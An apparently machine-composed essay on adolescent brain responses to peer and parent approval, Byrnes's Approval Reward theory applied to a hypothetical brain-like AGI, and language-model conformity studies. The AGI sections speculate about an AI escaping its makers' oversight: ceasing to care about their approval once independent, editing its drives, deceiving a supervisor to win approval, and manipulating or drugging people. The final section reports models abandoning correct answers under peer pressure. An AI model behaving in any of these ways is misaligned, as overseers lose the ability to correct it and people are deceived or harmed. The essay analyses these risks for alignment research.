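Venticinque, McMillan and Guyer (2024), in *Expanding understanding of adolescent neural sensitivity to peers*, describe research in which adolescents who were further through puberty took fewer risks with peers present than alone. Findings like this fit poorly with the idea that puberty makes peers so rewarding, because the most physically mature teenagers should then be especially affected by peers.

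Willoughby, Heffer and colleagues (2021), in *An ERP investigation of children and adolescents' sensitivity to wins and losses*, point out that activity in the ventral striatum is associated with avoiding peers' disapproval as well as gaining their approval. A boy enjoying his friends' attention and a boy dreading their laughter might therefore produce similar scans.

### Friends in the control room

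In the best-known test of the account, *Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking* (2011), Chein, Albert and colleagues scanned only 14 adolescents aged 14 to 18, 14 young adults aged 19 to 22, and 12 adults aged 24 to 29. The participants played a driving game like the Dutch one, in which they chose whether to brake or drive on at 20 yellow lights per round and earned more money for finishing faster.

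Each player brought two friends of the same sex and about the same age. The player drove two rounds alone and two while the friends watched on a monitor in the scanner's control room. The friends spoke to the player over an intercom only between rounds. The researchers asked them to avoid comments that might sway the player, but had them mention that they had predicted how the player would do.

Adolescents drove through more yellow lights when their friends watched (p = 0.025). This was a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the expected direction, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. The older groups showed no significant increase, but the difference between the age groups was not significant either (p = 0.084). The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence for the difference in behaviour that the scans were meant to explain.

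The brain results were clearer. When friends watched, adolescents had more activity in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that also responds to rewards. Neither older group showed this increase. Adolescents also had more activity in both regions when they drove on than when they braked.

Several prefrontal regions were more active in adults than in adolescents, whether or not anyone was watching. But activity in the main prefrontal region that Chein and colleagues examined didn't differ between driving on and braking, and the age groups took similar risks when alone. The experiment therefore supports the dual-systems account's claim about reward better than its claim about self-control.

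Thirty of the participants also completed the Resistance to Peer Influence scale. Those who described themselves as less resistant showed a larger increase in ventral striatum activity when their friends watched, with a correlation of −0.54. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to −0.75, so the link could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

Chein and colleagues concede that the extra activity could reflect uncertainty, distraction or the number of button presses, though they would have expected those to affect activity in other regions too. It's also hard to tell whether their result has anything to do with approval. A girl who hears that her friends have predicted how she will drive may want to live up to their expectations, or their company may make the game more exciting.

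The number of participants is a further problem. When the same people play under two conditions, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about

d = 2.8 / √n

where n is the number of people and d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. For 14 adolescents, d is about 0.75, which is a large effect. If the true change is smaller, a study of this size will usually miss it, and when it does find one, it will tend to exaggerate it.

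### Later scans with peers watching

Later studies have partly reproduced the result. In *Age Differences in the Impact of Peers*, Smith, Steinberg and colleagues (2015) again found that being watched by peers increased activity in adolescents' reward regions, but Chein and Steinberg were both on the team. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes scans of 28 adolescents aged 15 to 17, in which the striatum was active when they made risky choices with peers present. Venticinque and colleagues cite a similar result for the nucleus accumbens in the balloon game.

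In *Risk-Taking Behavior in a Computerized Driving Task*, a Finnish team (Vorobyev, Kwon and colleagues, 2015) adapted the driving game and analysed scans of 27 men aged 18 or 19. Partway through, the researchers told them that their next results would be displayed at school, where their peers could compare times. The players then drove through about one more yellow light out of 19. Activity rose in the caudate, a different part of the striatum, when players learned the outcome, not when they decided. Because the competitive rounds always came last, practice could account for some of these changes. The study also included no older adults, so it can't show that the response is specific to young people.

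The Finnish scans also challenge the idea that prefrontal activity restrains risk-taking, because they show that it can accompany risky choices as well as careful ones. When players who seldom took risks did take one, they had more activity in two medial prefrontal areas than frequent risk-takers had. Vorobyev and colleagues suggest that taking a risk required more effort from the cautious players.

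Hardly any of these studies include children, who are needed to show that something changes at adolescence. Willoughby and colleagues tested 443 Canadians aged 8 to 16, using scalp electrodes instead of a scanner. Electrodes locate brain activity poorly but time it to within a few thousandths of a second. The participants played a balloon game either alone or believing that a pupil at another school was watching. The researchers measured a brain wave that peaks about a third of a second after feedback and is usually larger when people pay more attention.

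Being watched increased this response to losses at ages 11 to 16, but not at ages 8 to 10. Among the adolescents, it was larger in those who said that the observer made them anxious. This fits the idea that teenagers begin to fear looking bad in front of peers. However, a higher score earned a better choice of gift, and the researchers had told participants that the observer would receive the same gift as they did. Some of the older participants may have minded losing because it let the observer down.

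### A mother's voice and a stranger's

None of these studies had a parent watching. The scans that newspapers might describe as teenagers tuning out their parents come from research on voices. In *A Neurodevelopmental Shift in Reward Circuitry from Mother's to Nonfamilial Voices*, Abrams, Mistry and colleagues (2022) scanned 24 children aged 7 to 12 and 22 adolescents aged 13 to 16. The participants heard nonsense words, each lasting just under a second, spoken by their own mother or by one of two women they didn't know. They also heard household noises, such as a dishwasher, and only had to press a button when they heard a cat.

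Younger children responded more to their mother, and older adolescents responded more to the strangers, in the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in judging the value of people and things. The researchers fitted a straight line to the difference in each region, and the lines crossed zero at ages 13.8 and 13.5.

In Stanford's announcement of the study, Digitale (2022) reported that around age 13, children's brains "no longer find their moms' voices uniquely rewarding". A straight-line trend can't reveal a turning point, although this wording suggests one at 13. If the mother's advantage over strangers shrank by one unit every year, from 6.8 units at age 7 to −2.2 at age 16, it would cross zero at 13.8, even though it shrank no faster that year than in any other.

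The response to the mother's voice didn't clearly decline with age. Compared with household noises, strangers' voices produced more activity in the two regions as age increased, while the mother's voice produced no significant increase. In regions involved in hearing and attention, the response to both kinds of voice grew with age. Across all ages, the mother's voice produced more activity than strangers' voices in several regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

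The strength of the age pattern is uncertain too. Abrams and colleagues searched the whole brain for places where activity changed with age. With 46 people and a threshold of p < 0.005, a spot needed a correlation with age of roughly 0.4 to count. Correlations that pass such a test tend to be inflated by chance. The researchers then checked whether activity in these regions could predict the age of participants left out of the calculation. The predicted and actual ages had a correlation of at least 0.34 for every region, but the researchers had already used the left-out participants' data to select the regions.

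The mothers' recordings may also have differed with the child's age. *Mothers adapt their voice during children's adolescent development* (Leipold, Abrams and Menon, 2022) analysed the voices of 50 mothers from the same imaging project and found that mothers of older children spoke at a lower pitch (a correlation of −0.38 with the child's age), even after allowing for the mother's own age. The sixteen-year-olds were therefore hearing somewhat different speech from the seven-year-olds. Abrams and colleagues found no significant link between the sound of a mother's voice and the brain response, which makes this explanation less likely, but a study of 46 people could miss a modest link.

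Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't establish that adolescents prefer their peers' approval. The strangers were adult mothers, not the participants' peers, and they expressed no opinion of anyone. A stranger's voice is also much less familiar than a mother's. Abrams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of family, and they cite evidence that adolescents' reward regions respond strongly to novelty.

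The same laboratory has since repeated the task with 40 typically developing and 39 autistic participants aged 7 to 17. *Brains of teens with autism 'tune in' less to unfamiliar voices* (Digitale, 2026) reports that unfamiliar voices became more engaging with age in the typically developing group, while the mother's voice remained "highly rewarding". The autistic teenagers instead responded increasingly to their mother's voice, and this pattern was strongest in those with the greatest social difficulties. This supports the idea that the response to voices is related to social life. But the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation, which helped to fund the study, notes that the study didn't directly measure participants' social interaction or their engagement with peers. Autistic teenagers may respond less to new voices because they meet fewer new people, or cause and effect may be reversed.

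### Comparing parents with actual peers

Some studies compare parents with teenagers. Morningstar, Grannis and colleagues (2019) describe one in *Associations Between Adolescents' Social Re-orientation Toward Peers Over Caregivers and Neural Response*. Adolescents watched videos of their own parents and of unfamiliar teenagers expressing emotion. The videos of teenagers produced more activity in the ventral striatum and in regions that help people work out what others are thinking. This is closer to a comparison of parents and peers than the voice experiment, but the peers were again strangers.

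*Differential effects of parent and peer presence on neural correlates* (van Hoorn, McCormick and colleagues, 2018) compared adolescents' brain activity during risk-taking with a parent present and with a peer present, and found that the two had different effects. Experiments of this kind usually include only peers. Venticinque and colleagues list the regions involved as the ventral striatum, a prefrontal region associated with self-control, and the temporoparietal junction, which is active when people think about what is in others' minds.

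A difference of this kind doesn't show whose approval matters more. An adolescent may value both equally but think about different things with each because she expects her mother to approve of braking and her friend to approve of driving on. The study also included only adolescents, so it can't show a shift from childhood.

Morningstar and colleagues asked 40 participants aged 8 to 19 to rate their closest friends and their parents on companionship, sharing secrets, satisfaction, emotional support and approval, and then scanned their brains. On a scale from 1 to 5, closeness averaged 3.87 for parents and 3.52 for friends. With each additional year of age, closeness was 0.07 points lower for parents and 0.07 points higher for friends, though the age trend for friends fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

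The gap shrank by about 0.14 points a year. It was 0.35 points at the average age of 13.9, so at that rate it would close 0.35 / 0.14 = 2.5 years later, at about 16 and a half. That is nearly three years after the crossing point for voices. There is no reason to expect the two ages to match, since the voice result concerns responses to unfamiliar women and the other concerns close relationships, but the difference shows that a single age for the turn to peers has little meaning.

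In the scanner, participants named the emotions on photographs of teenagers' faces. Age on its own made no significant difference to brain activity. Participants who were closer to friends than to parents had less activity in prefrontal areas on both sides of the brain, which Morningstar and colleagues think may reflect less self-control in response to peers. The researchers had also expected these participants to have more activity in reward regions such as the ventral striatum, but found no such overall difference. Every face was a teenager's, so the prefrontal result might not be specific to peers. Testing this would require a comparison with adults' faces, ideally including those of the participants' own parents.

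### From an active region to a feeling

Many interpretations of these scans start from an active region and infer what the person felt. How safe that is depends on what else activates the region. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ventral striatum responds in 80% of situations that people find rewarding and in 40% of those they don't, such as ones that are merely new or worrying. If we think beforehand that a teenager is as likely as not to find a voice rewarding, then after seeing the activity the probability is

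(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The scan has raised the odds from even to two to one, which is useful evidence but far from enough to identify a feeling with certainty. Concluding that the person scanned wants the speaker's approval would require a further inference.

People's reports of how they feel can differ from what brain imaging shows. In *Developmental changes in the neural responses*, Takamura, Nishitani and colleagues (2015) showed 85 Japanese boys and young men silent videos of their own mother smiling and of another participant's mother smiling. The researchers measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain by shining light through the forehead, and asked participants to rate how much comfort each face gave them on a scale from 0 to 10.

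| Age | Where own mother's smile produced the stronger response | Comfort from own mother | Comfort from unfamiliar mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Right side | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| 12–15 | Left side | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 19–26 | Nowhere detected | 7.3 | 4.7 |

These results show that a brain response can disappear while the feeling that researchers associate with it remains. The young men found their mother's smile far more comforting than a stranger's, by a margin at least as large as among the nine-year-olds, although the brain measurements alone might suggest that they no longer cared about it. The method can't measure activity in the ventral striatum, so the results don't contradict the voice study.

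Researchers can also test whether people will make an effort for a supposed reward. In *Personally valued voices engage reward-motivated behaviour and brain responses*, Kanber, Roiser and McGettigan (2025) had adult fans of four pop stars press a key quickly to hear a voice. The fans took 241 milliseconds on average to respond for their idol's voice, and 247 milliseconds for either an unfamiliar athlete's voice or a plain tone. They rated the athlete's voice as much more pleasant than the tone, but didn't respond any faster to hear it. When the researchers scanned fans, the idol's voice also produced the strongest response in reward regions. If teenagers tried harder to hear an unfamiliar woman than to hear their mother, that would be better evidence of a changed preference than the scans in the voice study.

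The same brain response can also be associated with more risk-taking in some teenagers and less in others. For *Temptations of friends*, Ambrosia, Eckstrand and colleagues (2018) scanned 50 adolescents aged 14 to 18 while they watched clips of their best friend looking happy. Among teenagers who readily returned their friend's good mood in conversation, a strong response in one prefrontal region was associated with more risk-taking in daily life. Among those who seldom returned it, a weak response in that region was associated with more risk-taking.

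Most of these studies also compare different people at different ages. Sixteen-year-olds who volunteer for a scan may differ in other ways from seven-year-olds whose parents volunteer them, and statistical corrections cannot remove every such difference. Researchers have begun to follow the same people over time instead. *Associations between peer attachment and neural correlates of risk processing across adolescence* reports on 167 adolescents whom researchers scanned every year for four years between the ages of 13 and 17 and asked about their attachment to peers and parents. The sample is much larger than in the earlier work, but the study began too late to capture changes at the beginning of puberty.

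Few studies in this field focus on parents. Venticinque and colleagues reviewed 18 fMRI studies in 2024 and classed only two under family. They also argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how adolescents notice and interpret what their peers do, which would help explain why some adolescents are much more responsive than others.

Researchers could study approval more directly by using it as the reward during a scan. Kanber and colleagues describe experiments in which people respond faster to earn a smile, a thumbs up or a spoken "Good job!", and in which the most valued rewards produce the strongest response in the ventral striatum. Researchers could offer the same words of praise from a parent and from a friend, testing the same children at ten, thirteen and sixteen, to see whether the effort children make for each changes along with the brain response. Including criticism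 would help to distinguish teenagers who enjoy their friends' approval from those who are mainly afraid of losing it.

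## Whether a brain-like AGI could come to prefer its peers' approval

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do roughly everything people can. In a brain-like AGI, learning and motivation would follow the same broad principles as in the human brain. Nobody has built one, but Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organization Astera, thinks someone may, and he has spent years asking which human drives its programmers should copy.

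Developers who gave an AGI the human drive for approval would presumably want it to care what they think. Most children start out caring what their parents think, and their peers' approval later comes to matter more. Whether an AGI might change similarly depends on how the drive works. Byrnes has proposed a mechanism for it.

### How Approval Reward works

Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system, meaning that it learns to repeat whatever triggers an internal signal called reward. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and several other areas start with no knowledge of the world and learn from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain genetically specified circuits that send out the reward signal, for instance when a hungry person eats.

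It is hard to see how such circuits could respond to approval. Genes can build a detector for sweetness, but the fact that Rita thinks you are stupid exists only as a pattern in the part of the brain that learns, and genes can't specify that pattern in advance. *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* (2022) sets out this problem. The 2024 essay proposes a solution, which we can follow through an example in which a man's boss turns to look at him:

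1. Innate detectors in his brainstem respond to her face and voice and signal that another person is present.
2. For a fraction of a second, his brain stops attending to his own bodily feelings. Any feeling that his cortex represents at that moment is therefore one he associates with her. If she looks pleased, the circuit registers her pleasure.
3. Her pleasure becomes a reward for him if he regards her as a friend, and a punishment if he regards her as an enemy.
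4. His arousal, a brief jump in alertness that tracks how much seems to be at stake, makes the reward larger or smaller.

Byrnes draws this as a circuit diagram, but a simple formula captures the main idea:

R = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems (negative if she seems displeased), a is arousal, and f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Suppose the man's boss and neighbour both seem pleased, with p = 0.5, but his arousal is 0.8 for the boss and 0.2 for the neighbour. He then gets a reward of 0.40 from his boss's pleasure and 0.10 from his neighbour's.

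So far the man only wants his boss to be happy. He comes to want her approval too because people set off the detectors most strongly when they make eye contact or speak to us, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us. We therefore learn to want them to feel good when they think about us. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward. When people who aren't thinking about us set off the same circuit, it produces concern for their welfare, which he calls Sympathy Reward.

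Byrnes used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they like or admire that person. He now thinks the desire depends on how much arousal the person evokes. Someone may react strongly to praise from a boss he only mildly admires. Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolized him. Practical power isn't the only source of arousal. Byrnes says he would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him.

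People also seek approval when nobody is there to give it. *Social drives 1* (2025) explains this by comparison with fear of spiders. If a spider were unpleasant only while you could see it, closing your eyes would solve the problem. But the brain also learns to predict its own innate reactions, and a strong enough prediction can set off the reaction by itself. Imagining a friend's admiration can likewise produce a real, though weaker, reward. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans may enjoy putting on a pair alone in his room. Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride, and guesses that some people turn their attention to how they look to others as often as 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

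All this is a hypothesis. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictions, but he calls his account of the approval circuit speculative. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. The theory fits everyday experience well, partly because he built it to.

### Learning that continues after childhood

Byrnes argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023) that people never stop learning from rewards. In each new setting, they drift towards whatever their innate drives reward there, so they learn one way of behaving with their parents, another with their friends and a third as adults at work. He contrasts this with the view that children learn habits from the rewards they get and then keep those habits for life.

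Byrnes thinks the second account is usually right. Parents' measurable effects on personality fade once children grow up, many American adults changed their minds about gay marriage, and some people behave very differently with family and with friends. New jobs, cities and relationships also make people try out new behaviour, so they eventually find what suits them. He accepts some exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

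The essay also argues that parents have little control over what a child finds rewarding, even while the child lives at home. A girl who enjoys a defiant thought is rewarded immediately and for exactly that thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Her parents' praise is less precise. They can't see the thought, they may praise her only a few times a day, sometimes just after she has got away with something, and she may not even like the praise. These numbers are only illustrative.

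Byrnes accepts Judith Rich Harris's view that ordinary parenting has little lasting effect on personality. Continuous learning would explain this, as well as her observation that children behave differently at home than elsewhere. But it conflicts with her claim that peers do have a lasting effect, because adults who unlearn what worked with their parents should also unlearn what worked in the playground. Accents are among Harris's best evidence for that claim, and Byrnes has to treat them as an exception.

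If an AGI learned in this way, it would keep lessons from its makers only as long as it continued to find them rewarding, even though it learned them first. The same would be true of lessons from other AGIs.

Early experience could still matter by determining which possibilities the AGI knows about. In *Heritability*, Byrnes notes that an average American has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living in the town of Churubusco, Indiana, while someone who grew up there has a much higher chance, partly because they know it exists. An AGI's makers might likewise introduce it to ways of cooperating with people that it would never have discovered alone. Early experience would matter less in this way for an AGI that explored more widely than any person can.

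### The argument for a shift

These ideas can be combined into an argument that an AGI might turn from its makers to its peers:

1. Programmers give an AGI something like the human drive for approval, so that it wants its makers to approve of it.
2. The AGI keeps learning from experience, and this changes how much each person's or system's approval matters to it.
3. Other AGIs become its most frequent company, or the company it most admires.
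4. Their approval therefore comes to outweigh its makers' approval.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. Byrnes has discussed at length whether programmers should copy the drive, and the idea of continuous learning comes from his 2023 essay, where he applied it to people. The claims about other AGIs are inferences. In the nearest published version, a reader of one of his 2025 essays asked whether an AGI would treat other AGIs as the ones whose approval counts.

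The argument is appealing partly because it fits a familiar picture of adolescence, which Byrnes shares. In *Heritability*, he writes that children's admiration for their parents typically weakens as they grow up, turns negative in puberty and may or may not return, while their admiration for friends and slightly older children grows. Research on adolescents supports the claim about friends better than the claim about parents. In Susan Harter's studies, parents' approval remained as closely linked to self-worth in adolescence as before. So even if an AGI did develop as a child does, we should be more confident that its peers would gain influence than that its makers would lose it.

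### Whether the drive would extend to other AGIs

Byrnes doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to want anyone's approval for its own sake unless programmers deliberately write that drive into its reward function, and nobody yet knows how. Without it, an AGI might still seek approval as a means to something else. It would not shift from wanting its makers' approval to wanting its peers', but this isn't reassuring, since Byrnes expects an AGI without such drives to be ruthless.

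If programmers did copy the drive, they would also need something like the innate detectors for human faces and voices. Byrnes suggests using ordinary machine-learning classifiers, tuned to people. An AGI that communicated only by exchanging data would have no face or voice to trigger these classifiers, so another AGI with the copied drive might work with it all day without caring about its approval.

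This is a serious objection, but the detectors in the human brain don't reliably exclude non-humans. The brain extends its reactions to things that resemble the ones that set off the detectors. People feel sorry for teddy bears and wonder what a cartoon character would think of them. Byrnes thinks Blake Lemoine extended sympathy too far when he tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA. AGIs built to work with people would probably talk like people, so one that had learned to recognize approval in human speech might also recognize it in another AGI's messages.

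The other AGI would also have to seem capable of being pleased. *Social drives 1* lists seeming like an automaton as one of several ways a person can fail to arouse sympathy. An AGI that understood how other AGIs worked might see them as automatons. But if it knew that it worked the same way, it might find their reactions easier to imagine than ours.

### Whether makers could fix whose approval counts

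Some animals learn whom to follow only during a short period early in life. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees, usually its mother but occasionally a boot or a box. *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* suggests that a crude innate detector in the brain could train a more precise one during those hours, after which the precise one would stay fixed.

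Programmers might try something similar with an AGI, though Byrnes describes the mechanism only in animals. They could let the AGI learn to recognize its makers, then freeze that part of the system while the rest kept learning. This would block the second step of the argument.

But the AGI's understanding of the world would keep changing. New people would take over from its makers, and it would develop concepts that it lacked when the programmers froze the detector. It could end up attached to the wrong thing, like a gosling that follows a boot. If the programmers let the detector keep learning, experience could lead it away from the makers instead. Byrnes sees a general dilemma in whether to keep updating an AGI's gut reactions, and says he finds both options intuitively unacceptable.

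An AGI might also try to prevent the shift. If it wants its makers to approve of it next year, it has a reason to make sure it still cares about their approval then, because otherwise it will probably put less effort into earning it. Unlike teenagers, an AGI might be able to edit its own drives. However, Byrnes thinks the human drive for approval mostly doesn't lead people to protect it in this way. People take pride in what they are doing now, and they are often happy for their values to change if the people they admire would approve. An AGI with human-like pride might therefore see a turn towards its peers as part of growing up.

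An AGI's makers would have several advantages over parents. They could inspect and test it before releasing it, and go back to an earlier version if something went wrong. If they learned to recognize its thoughts, they could reward the right ones as precisely and as often as a child's brain rewards defiance. They could also prevent it from ever classifying a person as an enemy by keeping f at +1. Byrnes has considered this last idea but worries that leaving out an emotion such as spite could make the AGI worse at simulating what people feel.

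Parents also have to deal with resistance that evolution probably built into their children. Byrnes cites the biologist Robert Trivers, who pointed out in the 1970s that parents' and children's evolutionary interests only partly overlap. Children who let their parents shape them completely would sometimes have lost out. An AGI would have no such evolutionary history, but programmers who copied human drives too faithfully might copy the resistance too.

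An AGI also wouldn't go through puberty unless someone built a counterpart to it. How much this matters depends on why adolescents turn to their peers. If hormones are the main cause, the comparison with an AGI fails on this point. But if peers already shape children in nursery school, as Harris thought, or if young teenagers conform mainly because their friends start pressuring them more, a change in an AGI's social surroundings could have a similar effect without anything like puberty.

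### Whether other AGIs would be better company

Byrnes imagines that AGIs could think perhaps 100 times as fast as people. An hour's conversation with a person would then take up 100 hours of the AGI's thinking time, much of which it would spend waiting for a reply. Another AGI could answer at once. By Byrnes's count, a person has about 200,000 hours of life experience by adulthood. An AGI could have the equivalent in 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, and spend most of that time among other AGIs.

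Other AGIs might also be easier to admire. In Byrnes's example, Bob loves wine, so he finds other wine enthusiasts exciting, comes to admire them and then wants them to admire him. AGIs with the same innate drives would tend to enjoy the same things, so the same process could draw them towards each other. They would also be useful to imitate. Byrnes thinks children look up to slightly older children because the older ones are doing what the younger ones most need to learn next, and an AGI would probably learn more about being an AGI from another AGI than from a person.

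All this assumes that there are several AGIs. Byrnes mostly has in mind a world in which one superintelligent system becomes dominant, perhaps as many copies with the same goal. A single system would have no peers, and copies would mostly approve of whatever the others already thought. Byrnes observes that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers because approval feels good. An AGI that could copy itself could make as many flatterers as it wanted. The danger would then be less that it adopted its peers' standards than that it stopped hearing criticism.

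Frequent correction could also drive an AGI away from its makers. When someone's disapproval hurts, people have an incentive to avoid that person, decide that his opinion doesn't matter, or find new friends who like what they do. If its makers corrected an AGI all day while other AGIs praised it, it might come to discount its makers' opinions, even if it spent equal time with both groups. This seems a likelier route to a shift toward peer approval than frequent contact alone, because Byrnes describes the incentive in people.

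### Whether peers' approval would outweigh makers'

Frequent contact with peers may do little by itself to make a brain-like AGI prefer their approval. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes says that a decision depends on how rewarding a thought is when it occurs, not on how much reward the action will bring in the long run. For example, whether a woman takes cocaine depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her at the time.

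Suppose that an AGI's arousal is 0.8 when it thinks of its maker and 0.1 when it thinks of another AGI, and that it deals with other AGIs 100 times as often. If each encounter brings mild approval (p = 0.5), then for every 0.4 units of reward it gets from its maker, it gets 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 units from other AGIs. Now it has to choose whether to do something that its maker would like and another AGI would dislike equally. The thought of doing it brings

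(0.8 × 0.5) − (0.1 × 0.5) = +0.35

so it sides with its maker, although other AGIs supply most of its reward. The result changes if it imagines ten AGIs disapproving at once and their disapproval adds up:

(0.8 × 0.5) − 10 × (0.1 × 0.5) = −0.10

For a brain-like AGI to prefer its peers' approval, each peer has to matter more to it, or it has to think of many peers at once. Frequent contact could help it think of many at once by making other AGIs the audience it habitually imagines. But contact might not have this effect, just as a man who spends all day with colleagues may still mainly wonder what his father would say.

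In Byrnes's theory, arousal depends largely on what is at stake. Makers who can retrain an AGI or shut it down have a great deal of power over it, so their approval should matter to it for as long as they keep that power. An AGI might therefore care intensely about its makers' opinion all through testing, then lose interest as it became independent, when they would most need it to care. This too is an inference from the theory, but Byrnes has a related worry that good behaviour may depend on some chance of getting caught, and so may collapse, even without peers, when one side is far more powerful.

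If peers' approval came to dominate, the result would depend on what the peers approved of, as it did for the Los Angeles pupils offered an exam course. AGIs that admired honesty towards people could help keep one another honest. Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people take pride in following social norms and are willing to punish those who break them. He credits this, more than clever rules, with keeping institutions working. A community of AGIs might be equally good at maintaining norms, including ones that harm people.

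An AGI that stopped caring about our approval might still care about our welfare, but Byrnes thinks this would be a poor substitute. *Social drives 1* argues that sympathy by itself pushes people towards making others happy against their will, for example by slipping antidepressants into their drinks. The wish for approval restrains us, because we don't want to be the kind of person who does that. Without that restraint, an AGI with sympathy might keep everyone permanently drugged.

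### Pride that doesn't depend on one audience

In 2026, Byrnes described two ways an AGI might come to take pride in a virtue, which he calls the "person-first" and "desire-first" pathways. In a person-first example, Bob might take up wine because his friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about it. In the desire-first version, he might start by loving the taste, then come to admire others who love it too, and end up proud of being one of them.

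The person-first pathway lets designers choose whose approval the AGI will seek. Suppose they choose a man called Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh will sometimes approve of something dishonest because he doesn't know better. Since the AGI is rewarded whenever Hugh approves, it may learn to seem honest to him, and to lie when lying is more likely to win his approval.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first pathway. He suggests giving an AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding things. It would then admire clear and truthful thinkers, and might come to take pride in being one. He bases this partly on his own experience. He says he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but is hardly bothered when he annoys people by disagreeing with them, provided he is confident he's right. One person's introspection is weak evidence for an engineering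 plan, and Byrnes himself expects the plan to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

The choice of pathway affects how much harm a shift could do. If an AGI is honest only because it wants Hugh's approval, it may stop being honest once it cares more about other AGIs' approval. That is less likely if its honesty comes from its own dislike of confusion, because it then depends less on whose approval the AGI wants. But the desire-first pathway may also make the shift more likely, since an AGI that admires clear thinkers could easily find that the clearest ones it knows are other AGIs. Byrnes doesn't discuss this possibility.

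It is also unclear how long pride can last without a real audience. Byrnes argues both sides in an imagined dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist points out that people try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a fictional hero, whom they can't fool or bribe. The pessimist answers that people start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power, so pride seems to need at least occasional contact with people who might object. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for three decades, but admits that Lee never had absolute power. His example therefore doesn't answer the pessimist's point. Byrnes concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the drives are set up the right way.

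### Whether people would still count

Byrnes also worries about where an AGI would draw its moral circle, the boundary around those whose feelings matter to it. It may care about people as little as most of us care about bacteria if the circle is too small, or divert resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears if the circle is too large.

He notes that social influence can move the boundary. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may begin to care about them after his friends do, and the reverse can happen too. An AGI's peers could therefore influence whom it cared about, as well as whose praise it enjoyed. If those it admired regarded people as unimportant, it might come to agree, even if its makers had started out inside the boundary.

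The reader who asked about other AGIs compared how an AGI might see us to how we see birds. We can often tell what birds prefer, but nobody worries about whether birds approve of their lunch or choice of partner. An AGI might likewise recognize our approval and give it as little weight. Byrnes replied that nobody can settle the question without a much more concrete design, since programmers would have various settings to adjust, including some with no counterpart in human or animal brains.

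The comparison with birds is a little unfair, because there was no selection pressure for humans to want birds' approval, whereas programmers would aim the AGI's drive at people from the start. But getting an AGI to notice human approval isn't enough to make it care much about it. On Byrnes's theory, people who could no longer affect the AGI's life might matter to it about as much as the admiring four-year-old mattered to Byrnes's son.

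Programmers could try to prevent this by permanently fixing the AGI's arousal in response to people at a high level. The AGI would then keep craving human approval even after it became powerful enough to manufacture that approval. Byrnes warns that a superintelligent system that wanted our admiration could brainwash us into adoring it, then alter our brains so that we could adore it more.

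## How present AI systems respond to other AI systems

Present AI systems are not brain-like AGI, and they are not known to have anything like the Approval Reward that Byrnes describes. Most rely on language models, which learn to predict human-written text and then receive further training to make them useful. Experiments on how these systems respond to each other therefore can't test Byrnes's theory, but they can show whether existing systems follow, imitate or protect other AIs, and whether we need to assume any regard for peers to explain that behavior.

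### Following a wrong majority

Many of the experiments copy Solomon Asch's work from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models by asking them questions, then asking again after saying that several other models all agreed on a different answer. When the other models' answer was wrong, the models gave up a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual recall questions without options.

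Changing an answer in this way can be sensible, because agreement is evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 80% sure of its own, so the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. If other models are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, each one that disagrees multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7. After two disagree, the odds are

4 × (0.3 / 0.7)² ≈ 0.73

and the model should switch. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, however, so their agreement should count for less.

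Models don't weigh evidence from their peers very well. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four models in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* and found that agreement among peers misled models that had been right more easily than it corrected models that had been wrong. Labelling a peer as an authority made models more likely to choose its answer, right or wrong. This looks more like excessive trust than a wish to be liked.

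The number of peers has mixed effects on conformity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B's conformity rose from 32.6% to 69.9% as the number of agents sharing the wrong answer grew from three to six out of six. Much of the increase came when the last dissenter joined the majority. But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ten other participants often had no more effect than five. The models in that study mainly moved towards answers they already found plausible.

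Role-play may also account for some of the conformity. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), three models almost never followed a wrong majority on an easy perceptual question. When the researchers named the experiment they were copying, two Llama models still didn't conform, but gpt-oss-120B did, apparently reproducing the experiment's famous result.

### AI majorities and human majorities

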